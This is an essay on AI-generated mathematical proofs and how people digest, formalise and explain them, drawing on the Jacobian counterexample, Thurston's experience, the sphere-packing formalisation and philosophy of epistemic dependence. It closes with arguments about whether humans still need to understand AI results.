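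The theorists found that their AI tools got about three-quarters of proofs right, so they needed experience to notice the errors. AI has since become much more reliable, and Lean can catch invalid steps, so the need to catch errors is now a weaker argument for traditional training. A mathematician still needs experience to recognise which results matter, to see what else an idea could prove, and to notice when a formal statement does not mean what its author intended.

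The theorists suggest that students write some papers without AI, even when AI would be faster, and learn to use AI in a separate track. They compare this to teaching children arithmetic without calculators. They also point out that after compilers made it unnecessary to write machine instructions, the best programmers still knew enough about how compilers worked to reason about their programs.

Aougab (2026), a mathematician at Haverford College, gives students similar advice in *Navigating the AI Crisis*. Some students have told him that their advisers want them to stop studying mathematics the old way and adapt entirely to AI. He thinks this is as misguided as it would have been to stop teaching integration when the program Mathematica could do it. He says students should keep reading the standard texts and struggling with exercises, alone and with others. He also says they should find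 out what AI can already do in their own field, because colleagues may soon stop valuing that kind of work.

Aougab also wants students to get better at explaining mathematics. He complains that leading graduate programmes spend little or no effort on teaching this, and recommends that students share lecture notes they have written and run their own seminars, where people can speak without fear of judgement. If AI produces most new proofs, explaining them becomes a larger part of a mathematician's job. He doesn't object to students using AI to understand mathematics that they then explain to others in a new way.

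Following this advice could hurt a student's career. A paper written without AI may take months longer, and good lecture notes count for little with a hiring committee that mainly rewards new theorems. Aougab urges students to compare their pay and working conditions, and to join or form unions, partly because they need paid time to think. A department that wants its students to write papers without AI would have to give them that time, and judge them on what they can explain as well as how much they publish.

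## How a result comes to be understood

Digesting a result means finding the idea that makes its proof work, removing what the proof does not need, finding where the method fails, connecting the result to theory people already know, and teaching it. This often takes many people and several decades. Mathematicians did most of this work within about a day for one AI result of July 2026, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

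### The Jacobian counterexample

The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one point, such as (*x*, *y*, *z*), into another. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant shows whether the map can be undone near a given point. If the determinant is not zero there, nearby points go to different places. According to the conjecture, a map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere never sends two points to the same place, however far apart they are.

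On 20 July, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* recounts, Levent Alpöge announced on X that the conjecture was false and thanked Anthropic's Fable for working during the World Cup final. His post gave a map with these three coordinates:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). A patient reader can confirm this by hand. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) checks the map in the proof assistant Isabelle. The entry is dated the same day, and Lean versions also appeared that day.

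None of this showed why such a map should exist. The next day, Tao wrote on his blog What's new that the bare formula looks like "a massive miracle" (*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, 2026). With polynomials of degree seven, the determinant could have degree 18, and 1,329 of its coefficients would have to cancel. (The post gives 1,299, an arithmetic slip.) Three such polynomials have only 360 coefficients between them, so a blind search would be very unlikely to find an example.

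Other mathematicians had already explained the map in geometric terms, and Tao rewrote the explanation with as little specialist theory as he could. The map amounts to multiplying a linear polynomial *at* + *b* by a quadratic *ct*² + *dt* + *e* to get a cubic. A cubic with three different roots splits into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, depending on which root goes with the linear factor, so three different pairs have the same product. But if the product changes slightly, its roots move only slightly, so somebody who knows roughly where the linear factor's root was can still recover both factors. The map can therefore be reversed locally but not globally, as a counterexample requires.

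Doubling one factor and halving the other leaves the product unchanged, so the factors need a fixed scale. They also must not share a root. Tao ensures both by requiring *a*²*e* − *abd* + *b*²*c* = 1, which fixes the scale and rules out a shared root, since a shared root would make the left side zero. He then keeps only products in which the coefficient of *t*² is 1, so *ad* + *bc* = 1. These two conditions on five numbers leave three free, the same as the number of coefficients left in the product.

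Using his formulas, we can translate the three points that go to (−1/4, 0, 0) into three ways of writing *t*² − 1/4:

- 1 × (*t*² − 1/4)
- (*t* − 1/2) × (*t* + 1/2)
- (−*t* − 1/2) × (−*t* + 1/2)

Here 1 counts as a linear polynomial with *a* = 0. Splitting *t*² − 1 in the same way gives a new example, in which the points (0, 0, −1), (1/2, −3, 26) and (−1/2, 3, 26) all go to (−1, 0, 0). Someone who had only checked the original formula would have had no obvious way to find these points.

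One step is still unexplained. The counterexample works only if the pairs that meet both conditions form ordinary three-dimensional space, so that polynomial formulas in three freely chosen numbers describe each pair. Tao proves this by calculation. In one case, the proof depends on the equations *b*²*c* = 1 and *bc* = 1 having only one solution, *b* = *c* = 1, although equations of this kind can have up to six. He sorted the possible restrictions on the product into three types and found that only one works, but he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for this. The post also does not cover how Fable found the map, and the conjecture for two variables is still open.

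Some explanations of a result cover more of it than others. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen used some simple properties to explain which combinations of *x*, *y* and *z* appear in the map, but not their coefficients. Tao's derivation produces the coefficients too.

### What Thurston learned from foliations

The Jacobian counterexample was easy to digest because it is three lines long and made of familiar parts. Longer results need people willing to spend years on them, and a rush of new theorems can drive those people away. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal in 1982, describes doing this to his own field when he was young. He began with foliations, ways of filling a space with layers like the pages of a book, and quickly proved several dramatic theorems, including one that identifies which spaces have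 a foliation. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were leaving the field and advising students not to enter it, because Thurston was "cleaning it out".

He thought the subject still had good questions. He thought one cause was his writing, which relied on background he had picked up from others and did not explain. His papers also contained hints that most readers found mysterious, such as a remark that one quantity measures the "helical wobble" of a foliation. The other cause he saw was his assumption that his colleagues wanted answers, when they also wanted to understand the subject themselves and needed theorems of their own to get credit.

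When Thurston later studied three-dimensional spaces, he worked differently. He conjectured that all such spaces have a certain geometric structure and proved this for a large class of them. He put most of his effort into explaining his way of thinking and was slow to publish all the theorems he could prove. He sent notes from his graduate course to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and seminars around the world worked through them, sometimes spending three weeks on one section. At a 1980 workshop, he found that he could explain some parts of the proof to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour for analysts, while the reverse was true for other parts. Other mathematicians then found their own proofs and developed new ideas from them, and the subject flourished.

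This approach had drawbacks. Thurston says he published less than he should have and got almost no feedback on the papers containing the main parts of his proof. We also have only his account of why one field shrank and the other grew, and the two subjects may have differed in other ways. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) adds that his 1976 paper on foliations had called for more work using his predecessors' geometric methods, because the foliations his method produced were hard to picture. Gaël Meigniez has since revisited those ideas and obtained unexpected results, so the field's decline was not permanent. *As Thurston Says*, a critique of how scholars use the 1994 essay, warns against drawing general conclusions from quotations by famous mathematicians, whose opinions about proof differ widely.

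Both of the causes Thurston named apply to the AI results of 2026. Many of the papers are hard to read, and no one else can now be the first to prove their theorems. The mathematician David Bessis describes a small-scale example of the second cause in *The fall of the theorem economy*. After leaving academia to found a company, he announced what he considers his best theorem on the last slide of a conference talk. He hoped a younger mathematician would write it up, but now thinks that his announcement removed the reason to do so.

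### A proof that outlives its experts

People can also lose an understanding they once had. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to more than 10,000 pages in several hundred articles by about a hundred mathematicians. Each part had at least one author who understood it. Daniel Gorenstein, who coordinated much of the work, announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but one large case was still an unfinished manuscript. Few young mathematicians entered the subject after the announcement. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with two books totalling about 1,200 pages.

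Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon meanwhile set out to rewrite most of the proof in one place while people who knew it were still alive. Gorenstein died in 1992, two years before the first volume appeared. By 2023 the project had reached its tenth volume, with Inna Capdeboscq as a new co-author, but was still unfinished. The new version should be much shorter than the original, partly because its authors know the final list of groups, which the first generation had to discover along the way.

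If its definitions are right, Axiom's formal proof of the classification greatly reduces the risk that the theorem is false. It does less to replace the ageing specialists, who can explain why the proof takes the route it does and which of its methods might work on other problems. A result can therefore go into epistemic debt decades after mathematicians first understood it.

### A library and a 200,000-line proof

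People also need to digest formal proofs. The contents of Mathlib, Lean's shared library, were chosen and organised by people so that others can use them. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Leonardo de Moura compares a mathematician leading a Lean project to a program manager, who designs the project's structure while people around the world fill in the gaps.

In March 2024, Sidharth Hariharan and Maryna Viazovska started a project to formalize Viazovska's 2016 proof of the densest way to pack equal spheres in eight dimensions. Nobody doubted the proof, but according to Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, the team wanted to understand it better and build tools for later work. The company Math, Inc. contributed for a while and then went silent. In February 2026 it used its AI system, Gauss, to finish the formal proof in five days. *Progress in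 Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project grew from about 20,000 lines to 80,000, and that a clean-up then reduced it to 60,000. It also reports that generating the proof was easier than cleaning it up.

Gauss next formalised Viazovska's proof for 24 dimensions from the paper alone. Scientific American quotes Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. as saying that the formal proof has around 120,000 lines, while EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* gives more than 200,000. The larger figure may include the 80,000 lines for eight dimensions, which added to Poiroux's figure make about 200,000. Math, Inc. (2026) says that Gauss cut the code from a peak of 500,000 lines to about 200,000.

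Lean accepts both proofs, but other mathematicians would find the code hard to build on. Gauss introduced many small definitions but left out the basic lemmas that let people use a definition without studying how it works. It repeated patterns where a person would have written one reusable lemma. Some of its proofs run to hundreds of lines, while others prove trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2, or special cases of theorems already in Mathlib. A later project that imported this code would also have to maintain it as Lean and Mathlib changed.

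One step in Viazovska's proof shows what the clean-up involves. The proof adds up the values of a function along a path, then replaces that path with a more convenient one that gives the same total. Gauss proved that this works for the particular shapes the proof uses. Hariharan and colleagues want a theorem that covers a much broader class of paths and that people could use in problems unrelated to spheres. Alex Kontorovich, whom Bessis quotes, calls such work "canonization" and says that it often changes the definitions and sometimes even the statement of the theorem. Gauss did prove one general result that the sphere-packing theorem did not strictly need. It concerns modular forms, the functions central to Viazovska's proof, and the team had already suggested it in the written plan that Gauss was following.

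Shorter proofs are often easier to understand. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) suggests measuring a proof's size relative to a shared library, so a proof gets shorter when it uses concepts already in the library. AI can make proofs longer than necessary by failing to define ideas it uses repeatedly. This account fits the sphere-packing code well, but not the Jacobian counterexample, where the formula is three lines long and the explanation takes several pages. Letovsky allows that there may be other criteria for comprehensibility.

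AI systems might do the clean-up themselves, but some evidence suggests that they do not do it by default. Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026), in *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, replayed the history of nine human Lean projects and repeatedly asked AI agents to "take the next step". Of the existing definitions that the agents changed, 59% to 92% contained a "sorry", Lean's marker for a missing proof, compared with 19% of those that people changed. People deleted definitions 8 to 86 times as often as the agents did, and worked more on the intermediate lemmas that connect the basic facts to the main theorem. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken. An agent might also reasonably respond to such a vague instruction by filling gaps first, so the experiment does not show how well it would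 reorganise a proof if asked.

### Explanations written by AI

How well AI explains mathematics seems to depend on the length of the proof and on how people use the AI. In February 2026, Daniel Litt, quoted by Bessis, found that many correct AI solutions to the first set of First Proof problems were very poorly written. Experts passed solutions to seven of the ten problems in the second set, and according to Tao they were grading the exposition too. But in October, Dana Moshkovitz found the much longer Unique Games paper unreadable without AI. Asking Astra specific questions helped her. Tao discussed the Jacobian counterexample with a chatbot and used the chatbot to confirm several calculations. Both are experts who knew what to ask and could judge the answers.

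A less experienced reader might accept an explanation that is fluent but wrong. Suppose a chatbot says that the Jacobian counterexample folds space, just as squaring folds the number line so that 2 and −2 both go to 4. This sounds plausible and correctly implies that several points go to the same place. But a fold has a crease where the determinant is zero, just as the rate of change of *x*² is zero at *x* = 0. The counterexample's determinant is −2 everywhere, so it has no crease and can't be a fold.

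Readers can often catch such mistakes by applying the explanation to a case where they know the answer. For example, the Jacobian conjecture is true for maps with one variable, so an explanation that would also produce a counterexample there cannot be right. Readers can also check which step uses each assumption, or use the explanation to make a new prediction, as we did with *t*² − 1. If the proof exists in Lean, they can check whether it contains the lemma described as essential. A wrong explanation could still pass a few tests, especially if the reader lets the same AI system choose them.

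### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Researchers have tested whether chess experts can learn from an AI system without any written explanation. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program's neural network for concepts that people might not know.

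The researchers defined a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, the numbers it computes while evaluating a position. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered, and looked for a simple direction that was consistently stronger or weaker in the preferred line. They then used example positions to try to teach each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, and kept only the concepts that helped it solve new positions. Finally, they removed concepts that they could reconstruct just as well from human games as from AlphaZero's.

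Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then took part in an experiment. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's solutions | Solved afterwards |
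|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. This is weak evidence that they had learned those particular concepts, because there were only four players and no comparison group. The later puzzles may have been easier by chance, or the players may have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

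It is also unclear how much the players understood. In one puzzle, AlphaZero first attacks with a bishop, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen to move it to immediately. The advanced pawn exposes Black's king, so White can later give up the queen and have the better position. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. This explains why the plan works in this one position and when it would fail, but Schut and colleagues had difficulty describing what the puzzles for one concept had in common, and they warn that their descriptions may be incomplete.

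Doing the same for mathematics would be harder. Schut and colleagues could look inside AlphaZero, and chess has a reliable measure of success. The companies whose models produced the 2026 proofs keep those models private, so outside mathematicians cannot look inside them. A mathematician could learn from worked examples to guess which method an AI system would use, but still be unable to explain why the method works.

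### Proposals to pay for explanations

Digesting the most important AI results might not cost much. In the earlier illustration, 74 results a year deserved attention, and each occupied three people for six months. That comes to about 110 full-time jobs, or $22 million a year at an assumed $200,000 per job, including overheads. Making this work good for a mathematician's career is harder. The mathematician G. H. Hardy, whom Bessis quotes, wrote that "Exposition, criticism, appreciation, is work for second-rate minds", and Bessis thinks hiring still reflects that attitude.

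Thurston wanted mathematicians to give credit for a much broader range of work than proving theorems. Tao wants less emphasis on solving a problem first and more on exposition, refereeing and textbooks. Ng (2026), in *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, goes further and would redefine a mathematician as someone who works on human understanding of mathematics. Under any of these schemes, a clearer second proof of the Unique Games Conjecture could earn its author a job. However, credit for theorems lasted partly because it was hard to fake. Bessis, who wants to replace the system, accepts that it limited favouritism. Committees would have to judge explanations more subjectively, and candidates could use AI to write many of them. Evidence that other people had learned from an explanation, such as papers that use its method, would help. These proposals would require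 many separate departments and funders to change their habits, and there is little sign yet that they have.

Tao also suggests a rule that a result should not be published, even if a proof assistant has verified the proof, unless its authors can show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. DeMillo and Lipton propose a similar test, in which AI companies send a speaker to a mathematical meeting to take questions from the audience. Either test would be harder to pass with a polished text alone. But if nobody could explain the proof of an important theorem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, people would still want to use the theorem, and would cite it from a website if journals refused it. A journal could instead publish the proof, clearly labeled as one that no person can yet explain. Both tests appear to remain proposals, although Tao lists a peer-reviewed video journal for research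 talks, Mathematical Discourse, that could support his rule.

The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), and more than 2,600 people have signed it. It suggests that mathematical organisations could require a human description of the central arguments in results obtained with automated tools, and asks them to insist on peer-reviewed publication. But it is not binding, and four months after it appeared, OpenAI posted its 722 manuscripts on its own GitHub page. The declaration also does not specifically address hiring or promoting people for explaining results.

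No institution appears to have set up the balance sheet of unexplained answers that Zittrain proposed in 2019. Mathematicians have some of the parts, including the Erdős problems database and Palomar, a registry of formalised proofs. A full balance sheet would have to record who can explain each result as well as whether a computer has checked it. Someone would also have to keep it up to date, because the people who can explain a result eventually retire or die, as with the classification of finite simple groups.

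## Whether people need to understand at all

Paying people to explain results makes sense only if the explanations benefit somebody, and there are several reasons to doubt that they do. People have always relied on knowledge they don't have themselves, and AI systems may soon be able to understand results for them. Some truths may have no explanation that a person could follow, and others may cost much less to explain in a few years.

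### Relying on other people's knowledge

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argues that people can rationally believe a claim without having the evidence for it. He believes that smoking causes lung cancer and that the theory of relativity is correct, but he doesn't have the evidence for either. He struggled with first-year calculus, so he may never be able to follow the evidence for relativity. But a layperson can have good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for a claim, even if the layperson could not carry out the research, judge it or understand it. People who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, because life is too short to check every belief.

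Scientists depend on one another in the same way. One of Hardwig's examples is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors about charmed particles, which exist only briefly. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and another 50 collecting data, then examined more than two million photographs to find 47 relevant events. One of the physicists told Hardwig that many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper had been calculated. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence for them, or some things are known by a community but not by any of its members.

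People also rely on processes that nobody can observe. Crooked Timber (2026) gives the example of the human brain, where we can often track the inputs and outputs but not what happens in between. A proof that no person has read might seem to be another case of this ordinary dependence.

The best reply uses Hardwig's own condition that a chain of trust "must end with someone who possesses the necessary evidence". No single physicist understood the whole experiment, but each part had someone who understood it and could be questioned by colleagues. Hardwig thinks a biased or dishonest expert is less dangerous among equals, because they can test the expert's arguments. Nobody can yet test the 17.4-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in this way.

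However, this reply works better against unexplained findings in science than against machine-checked proofs. Someone who has read the formal statement, run several kernels and learned how they work has strong evidence that the theorem is true, so the chain does end with a person, though that person cannot say why the theorem is true. Hardwig's argument therefore justifies believing the theorem, but it doesn't show that people lose nothing by leaving it unexplained.

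In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén argues that experts should still evaluate the evidence for themselves. This matters to everyone who relies on them. If ten number theorists accept a theorem only because Lean verified its proof, their agreement adds no evidence beyond that verification.

### Letting AI do the understanding

The tests of understanding used so far concern only what somebody can do with a result, so an AI system could pass all of them. AI systems have already improved on some of the October results, and agents repaired faulty steps in the formal proof about the low-degree test. Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, reports that the systems he has worked with produce "beautiful new ideas", and he expects every researcher to experience being unable to keep up. Dynomight answers "Maybe!" to the obvious conclusion that human brains should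 be removed from the work entirely.

If AI can reliably apply, extend and repair a result, a person who spends six months learning the proof may add nothing to what anyone can do with it. On this view, an unread proof is hardly a debt, since an AI system can explain it whenever somebody asks.

Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, disagrees. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), he argues that people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know. When non-mathematicians ask a mathematical question, it probably isn't the one whose answer would help them most. Mathematicians who answer it without learning more about the problem are unlikely to give them what they need. Cohn says this is why applied mathematics often requires close collaboration between people with different expertise.

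In *Why Correct Answers Are Not Enough*, Yang (2026) describes an AI system that plans public services for several districts. A machine-checked proof shows that no permitted plan costs less, but some residents object that they would wait far too long. Suppose the service is an ambulance service, and the cheapest plan costs $10 million a year but leaves one district waiting 90 minutes. Another plan costs $11 million a year, and nobody waits more than 20 minutes. The proof is correct, but the residents want to know whether a 90-minute wait should be allowed. Experts can use AI to add a limit on waiting times and find out what it would cost, if they understand what the first plan left out.

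The example supports Cohn only in part. The residents could see the problem without knowing any mathematics, and a good AI system might have asked about waiting times at the start. The residents needed to understand their own needs and the plan's assumptions, but not the proof. Cohn's argument is more convincing when people don't know that a question exists. Before anyone knew that the enzyme that aspirin blocks has two forms, nobody could have asked for a drug that blocks only one. An AI system might suggest such a drug unprompted, but somebody would still have to judge whether it was worth developing.

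Cohn also cites Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the abc conjecture, a problem in number theory. Other mathematicians have not been able to fully understand it, so it has had little influence. Cohn assumes for the sake of argument that the proof is valid. But mathematicians can't safely build on a theorem they aren't sure is true, so the case does not show how much influence an equally obscure proof would have if Lean had accepted it.

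AI may depend on human understanding. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, follows a group of social scientists and computer scientists who describe large AI models mainly as a technology for using knowledge other people have accumulated. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, reports that, according to practitioners, training on published papers and online forums worked less well than AI companies had hoped, so they paid mathematicians to write new material. If AI systems learn best from mathematics that people have understood, their performance could also suffer when people stop understanding it. But AI companies may find other ways to train their systems, such as having them practise on problems that Lean can check.

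Collas concedes that AI systems may one day choose their own definitions and concepts, which is a large part of building a theory, but he argues that somebody must still recognise a good choice. A system trained to rank definitions learns from some existing measure of quality, whereas the value of a definition depends on what people later build with it. Human mathematicians can't predict that either, so this is a reason to doubt anyone's early rankings, but not to think that people will always rank definitions better.

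### Keeping people in charge

In his December essay, Braverman gives a different reason for people to keep their mathematical skills. Twenty years ago, society needed mathematically trained people to build complex systems. He thinks it now needs them to keep humans in charge of those systems, because nobody can govern machines if everyone accepts their output blindly. He calls competent people in industry, government and daily life a form of "defense in depth", an extra layer of protection in case the others fail.

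Idrissi uses AI systems to check one another, but says that their agreement is "not a vote that settles the matter", partly because their errors are not independent. Suppose two AI checkers each miss 2% of the errors in a set of results. If they miss errors independently, only 0.04% will get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 2% will get past both, and a third checker of the same kind will not help. A person who catches half of those remaining errors would reduce the share missed to 1%. A human checker can therefore be useful even if they are much worse than the AI systems overall, as long as they catch errors the systems miss.

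Braverman's argument shows that people need general competence more than it shows that they need to understand each result. A drug regulator can work well without knowing how modafinil works. But people have to practise to stay competent, and working through new results is one way to do so. This gives mathematicians a reason to work through enough results to keep their skills and train their successors, but it doesn't require them to work through all 372 problems in OpenAI's October release.

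*The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, a report by the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences quoted by Tao (2026), claims more broadly that people will remain essential for finding promising questions, providing key ideas, judging whether AI results are reliable, developing understanding and putting discoveries to use. The claim about key ideas already looks doubtful if Sahai is right about the systems he has used. The claim about judging reliability is safer, because a company that wants to sell a system should not be the only one to assess it.

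Braverman also argues that people must decide which mathematics matters. Most theorems have no direct practical use, so their importance depends on what people value, and "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*". Critics may say that mathematicians are changing the rules because they have started to lose. Braverman replies that nobody would accuse gold appraisers of moving the goalposts if somebody invented alchemy and the price of gold collapsed the same day. Thurston argued in 1994, long before AI could compete with mathematicians, that they produce understanding rather than theorems, so the idea is not just an excuse invented in 2026.

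### Results with no short explanation

Some results may be impossible to explain to anyone. The philosopher David Weinberger suggests that machine learning often works because it doesn't have to reduce the world to rules people can understand. In his Aeon essay *Our world is a black box*, he imagines a system called DeepMetab that predicts how the human body will react to almost anything. Doctors come to treat it as their most important source of knowledge about the body, although they can't understand how it produces its answers. In another example, a pattern of veins in the eye might predict arthritis, but only if 50 other factors in a patient's health record have particular values.

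Weinberger (2023), in *A Plea for Inexplicability*, does not want people to stop looking for explanations, which he treats as tools that need to be only accurate enough for the task. Physicists can calculate how long a coin takes to fall from the Leaning Tower of Pisa, but a perfect prediction would have to account for the air stirred by nearby pigeons and the pull of distant stars. He also accepts that some things are unexplained only because nobody has found the explanation yet.

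Counting shows why short explanations can be rare. Ten yes-or-no factors can occur in 1,024 combinations, so there are 2^1024 possible rules that give a yes or no for each combination. Fewer than 2^1000 descriptions are shorter than 1,000 binary digits, so fewer than one rule in 16 million has a description that short. Every other rule takes at least 1,000 digits to describe, almost as many as the 1,024 needed to list all its answers.

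However, nobody could learn most of those rules from examples, because knowing the answers for some combinations doesn't help predict the others. A system that correctly predicts new cases must have found some regularity, even if it is too complicated for people to follow. Weinberger's suggestion is therefore plausible for some predictions, but a system's success is evidence that there is something to explain.

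Mathematics has a similar limit, because some short theorems have only extremely long proofs. Otherwise, a program could calculate a maximum length for a statement's shortest proof, if the statement has one, and then find out whether it was provable by trying every proof up to that length. Logicians have shown that no program can do this for all statements.

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) distinguishes results that people have not yet explained from those they never could. He calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if they do not then know all the parts of it that matter for justifying the result. The process is "essentially" opaque if they could never know them all, because of the kind of being they are. The way modafinil works is opaque to today's pharmacologists, but they may still discover it. Humphreys thinks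 most computer simulations are essentially opaque to people, because the calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to follow.

Other philosophers think the division is less sharp. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees, and *Opacity thought through* measures it by how hard it is for people to know and understand why a method produces its outcomes. This fits mathematics well, where the proof about odd numbers is easy to follow, the four-colour proof is much harder, and the Riemann proof is harder still. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that the opacity of some simulations and machine learning systems does not come from people's limitations at all. If so, training their users better would not remove it.

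Even so, people can explain an outcome without following every step that led to it. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer tracking every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a mountain of tape in which nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature. Yet physicists can explain why water cools without tracking its molecules. The same may be true of the Riemann proof. If 100 people each read 20 pages a day, they could get through the estimated 250,000 pages in 125 days. Each would have read only 1% of the proof, and they might still not know why the hypothesis is true. A single reader might learn why from a shorter proof.

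Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) offers some grounds for hope. Relativity and quantum mechanics took brilliant people centuries to develop, but universities now routinely teach them to undergraduates. The historical record is biased, though, because until recently people could find only theories that somebody was able to understand. We therefore can't use it to estimate how many theories nobody can understand.

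Failing to find an explanation doesn't show that none exists. The Jacobian counterexample looked like a miracle at first, but mathematicians explained most of it within a day. The 17.4-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't rule out a shorter one. It is therefore safer to treat the results of 2026 as not yet explained than as unexplainable.

### Waiting for a cheaper explanation

Even if people will eventually want an explanation, they may not need it now. Suppose that explaining a result would cost $10,000 today and $2,000 in two years, when AI tools are better. Waiting saves $8,000. If not understanding the result causes an expected loss of *L* dollars a year, waiting two years loses 2*L*. Waiting is therefore better if *L* is below $4,000. More generally, waiting is better if the yearly loss multiplied by the number of years is less than the saving.

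The loss should include both accidents and missed opportunities, such as new drugs that an explanation would have suggested. The table uses illustrative figures to show how other circumstances change the choice.

| Situation | Explain now | Wait two years | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 1 a year | 10 | 2 + 2 = 4 | Wait |
| High stakes: loss of 6 a year | 10 | 2 + 12 = 14 | Explain now |
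| Irreversible use: each year also causes a later loss of 5 | 10 | 2 + 2 + 10 = 14 | Explain now |
| 30% chance that the experts leave and the later cost is 40 | 10 | 13.4 + 2 = 15.4 | Explain now |
| 90% chance that nobody will need the explanation in two years | 10 | 0.2 + 2 = 2.2 | Wait |

The last three rows also assume a loss of 1 a year. In the irreversible case, engineers might build an unexplained result into medical implants. If someone found an explanation two years later, the engineers could stop making the implants, but doctors could not easily remove those already in patients. In the fourth row, waiting becomes the worse choice once the chance that the experts will leave reaches about 16%.

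For much of pure mathematics, the yearly loss is probably close to zero. In *Care for a little more AI?*, Duminil-Copin (2026) thinks it would be absurd to deny that AI will help with problems that have direct and urgent applications. For the rest of mathematics, he questions whether people need a rapid supply of AI proofs. If nobody needs a proof quickly, people can usually wait for the explanation too, unless the experts are about to retire.

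This calculation is difficult mainly because people have to estimate the loss from not understanding something they don't understand. A team that estimates a loss of 1 a year might have overlooked a failure that would make it 6. Explaining results may also become easier only if somebody keeps doing it, because experts who wait for better tools may lose the skills to use them. A sensible compromise is to explain the results with the highest stakes now, along with enough others to keep people in practice.

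### Whether to leave problems unsolved

Some mathematicians would rather slow the supply of results, or even keep certain problems away from AI. Willison (2026) quotes Tao's concern that people are using up good open problems in a "non-renewable fashion". Tao adds that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a huge AI effort to solve it before the original project has reached its full potential. If researchers respond by keeping their ideas secret, the whole field will suffer.

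The Oxford mathematician András Juhász opposes restrictions of this kind. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he argues that people should preserve their ability to understand and explore mathematics, but shouldn't keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. He asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who could find a cure in weeks with AI but refuse to use it because they value the experience of running experiments. He says that excluding AI from mathematical problems works against the public good if those problems matter to the public, and that if they don't, mathematicians have to explain why the public should pay for research on them.

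Juhász's analogy is strongest for mathematics that people urgently need. Cancer patients die while they wait for a cure, but few people are harmed if a theorem about prime numbers is proved ten years later. He also points out that a readable AI proof gives people new techniques to study. That is true of the unit distance disproof, but much less true of the Riemann archive. His argument is a good reason both to let AI solve problems and to ask for readable proofs.

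Leaving a problem unsolved avoids epistemic debt, but people then have neither the answer nor the explanation. Students can still learn from solved problems, as they always have, but they lose the chance to solve them first. Giving more credit for explanations could partly make up for that loss without leaving theorems unproved.

Solving today's problems would not finish mathematics. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, Calegari (2026) imagines AI solving every problem in the Langlands program, a vast set of conjectures linking number theory to other fields. He says that thinking this had "solved number theory" would be as naive as thinking that the periodic table solved chemistry.

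### Where the two sides differ

People disagree about how much they can safely leave to AI, and experiments could settle some of this disagreement. Hardly anyone argues that everybody must understand everything. Cohn accepts that human knowledge will always have enormous gaps, and expects AI's knowledge to have them too.

Cohn's claim that people without understanding cannot ask for what they need is relatively easy to test. Researchers could give the same AI system and the same loosely described design problem to two groups of engineers, only one of which had studied the relevant mathematics. Judges who did not know which group produced each design would then test how well it worked. Cohn's argument would be much weaker if the untrained engineers did just as well, and much stronger if they got correct answers to the wrong questions.

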